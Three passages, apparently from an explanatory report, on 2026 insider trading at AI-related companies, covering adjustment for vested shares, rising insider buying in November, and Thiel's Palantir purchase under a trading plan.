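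An analyst can allow for newly vested stock by dividing the shares an insider chose to sell by all the shares she could have sold, including those that vested during the period. An executive who starts the year with 1 million shares, receives 100,000 more after tax and sells 100,000 has sold 9% of what she could, but still owns 1 million shares. None of the published market totals makes this adjustment. Among the AI insiders whose holdings can be estimated, Stevens's sale of about 13% in the late summer of 2026 was unusual compared with his earlier pattern. The sales by Teter and Bezos do not look large on this measure.

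More insiders bought when prices fell in November. Ehsan reports that the ratio of buyers to sellers reached 0.56, up from about 0.2 in January and the highest since May 2025. Sellers still outnumbered buyers, which is normal because executives often treat their stock as a source of cash, according to Insider Monkey's *10 Stocks that Insiders Are Buying Right Now* (2026). InsiderPrint's *Insider Buying Report, November 2026* (2026) reports that insiders still sold about seven times as much stock by value as they bought. The increase in buyers suggests that insiders care about price, since a lower price alone should not have tempted them back if they had lost faith in their companies. However, most of these buyers work outside AI, and heavy insider buying in 2008 came before further losses.

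Thiel's purchase would be surprising if he thought the shares were fully priced or had hidden doubts. He signed the trading plan on August 19, 93 days before the purchase, which is barely more than the minimum wait, so the purchase reflects what he thought before the November fall. The six-month rule on insiders' trading profits also kept him from profiting from a quick resale. But $122 million is a small stake for a billionaire who co-founded the company. And because Palantir sells software to governments and businesses, he could think its shares were cheap without having any view on how much better the next AI models will be.
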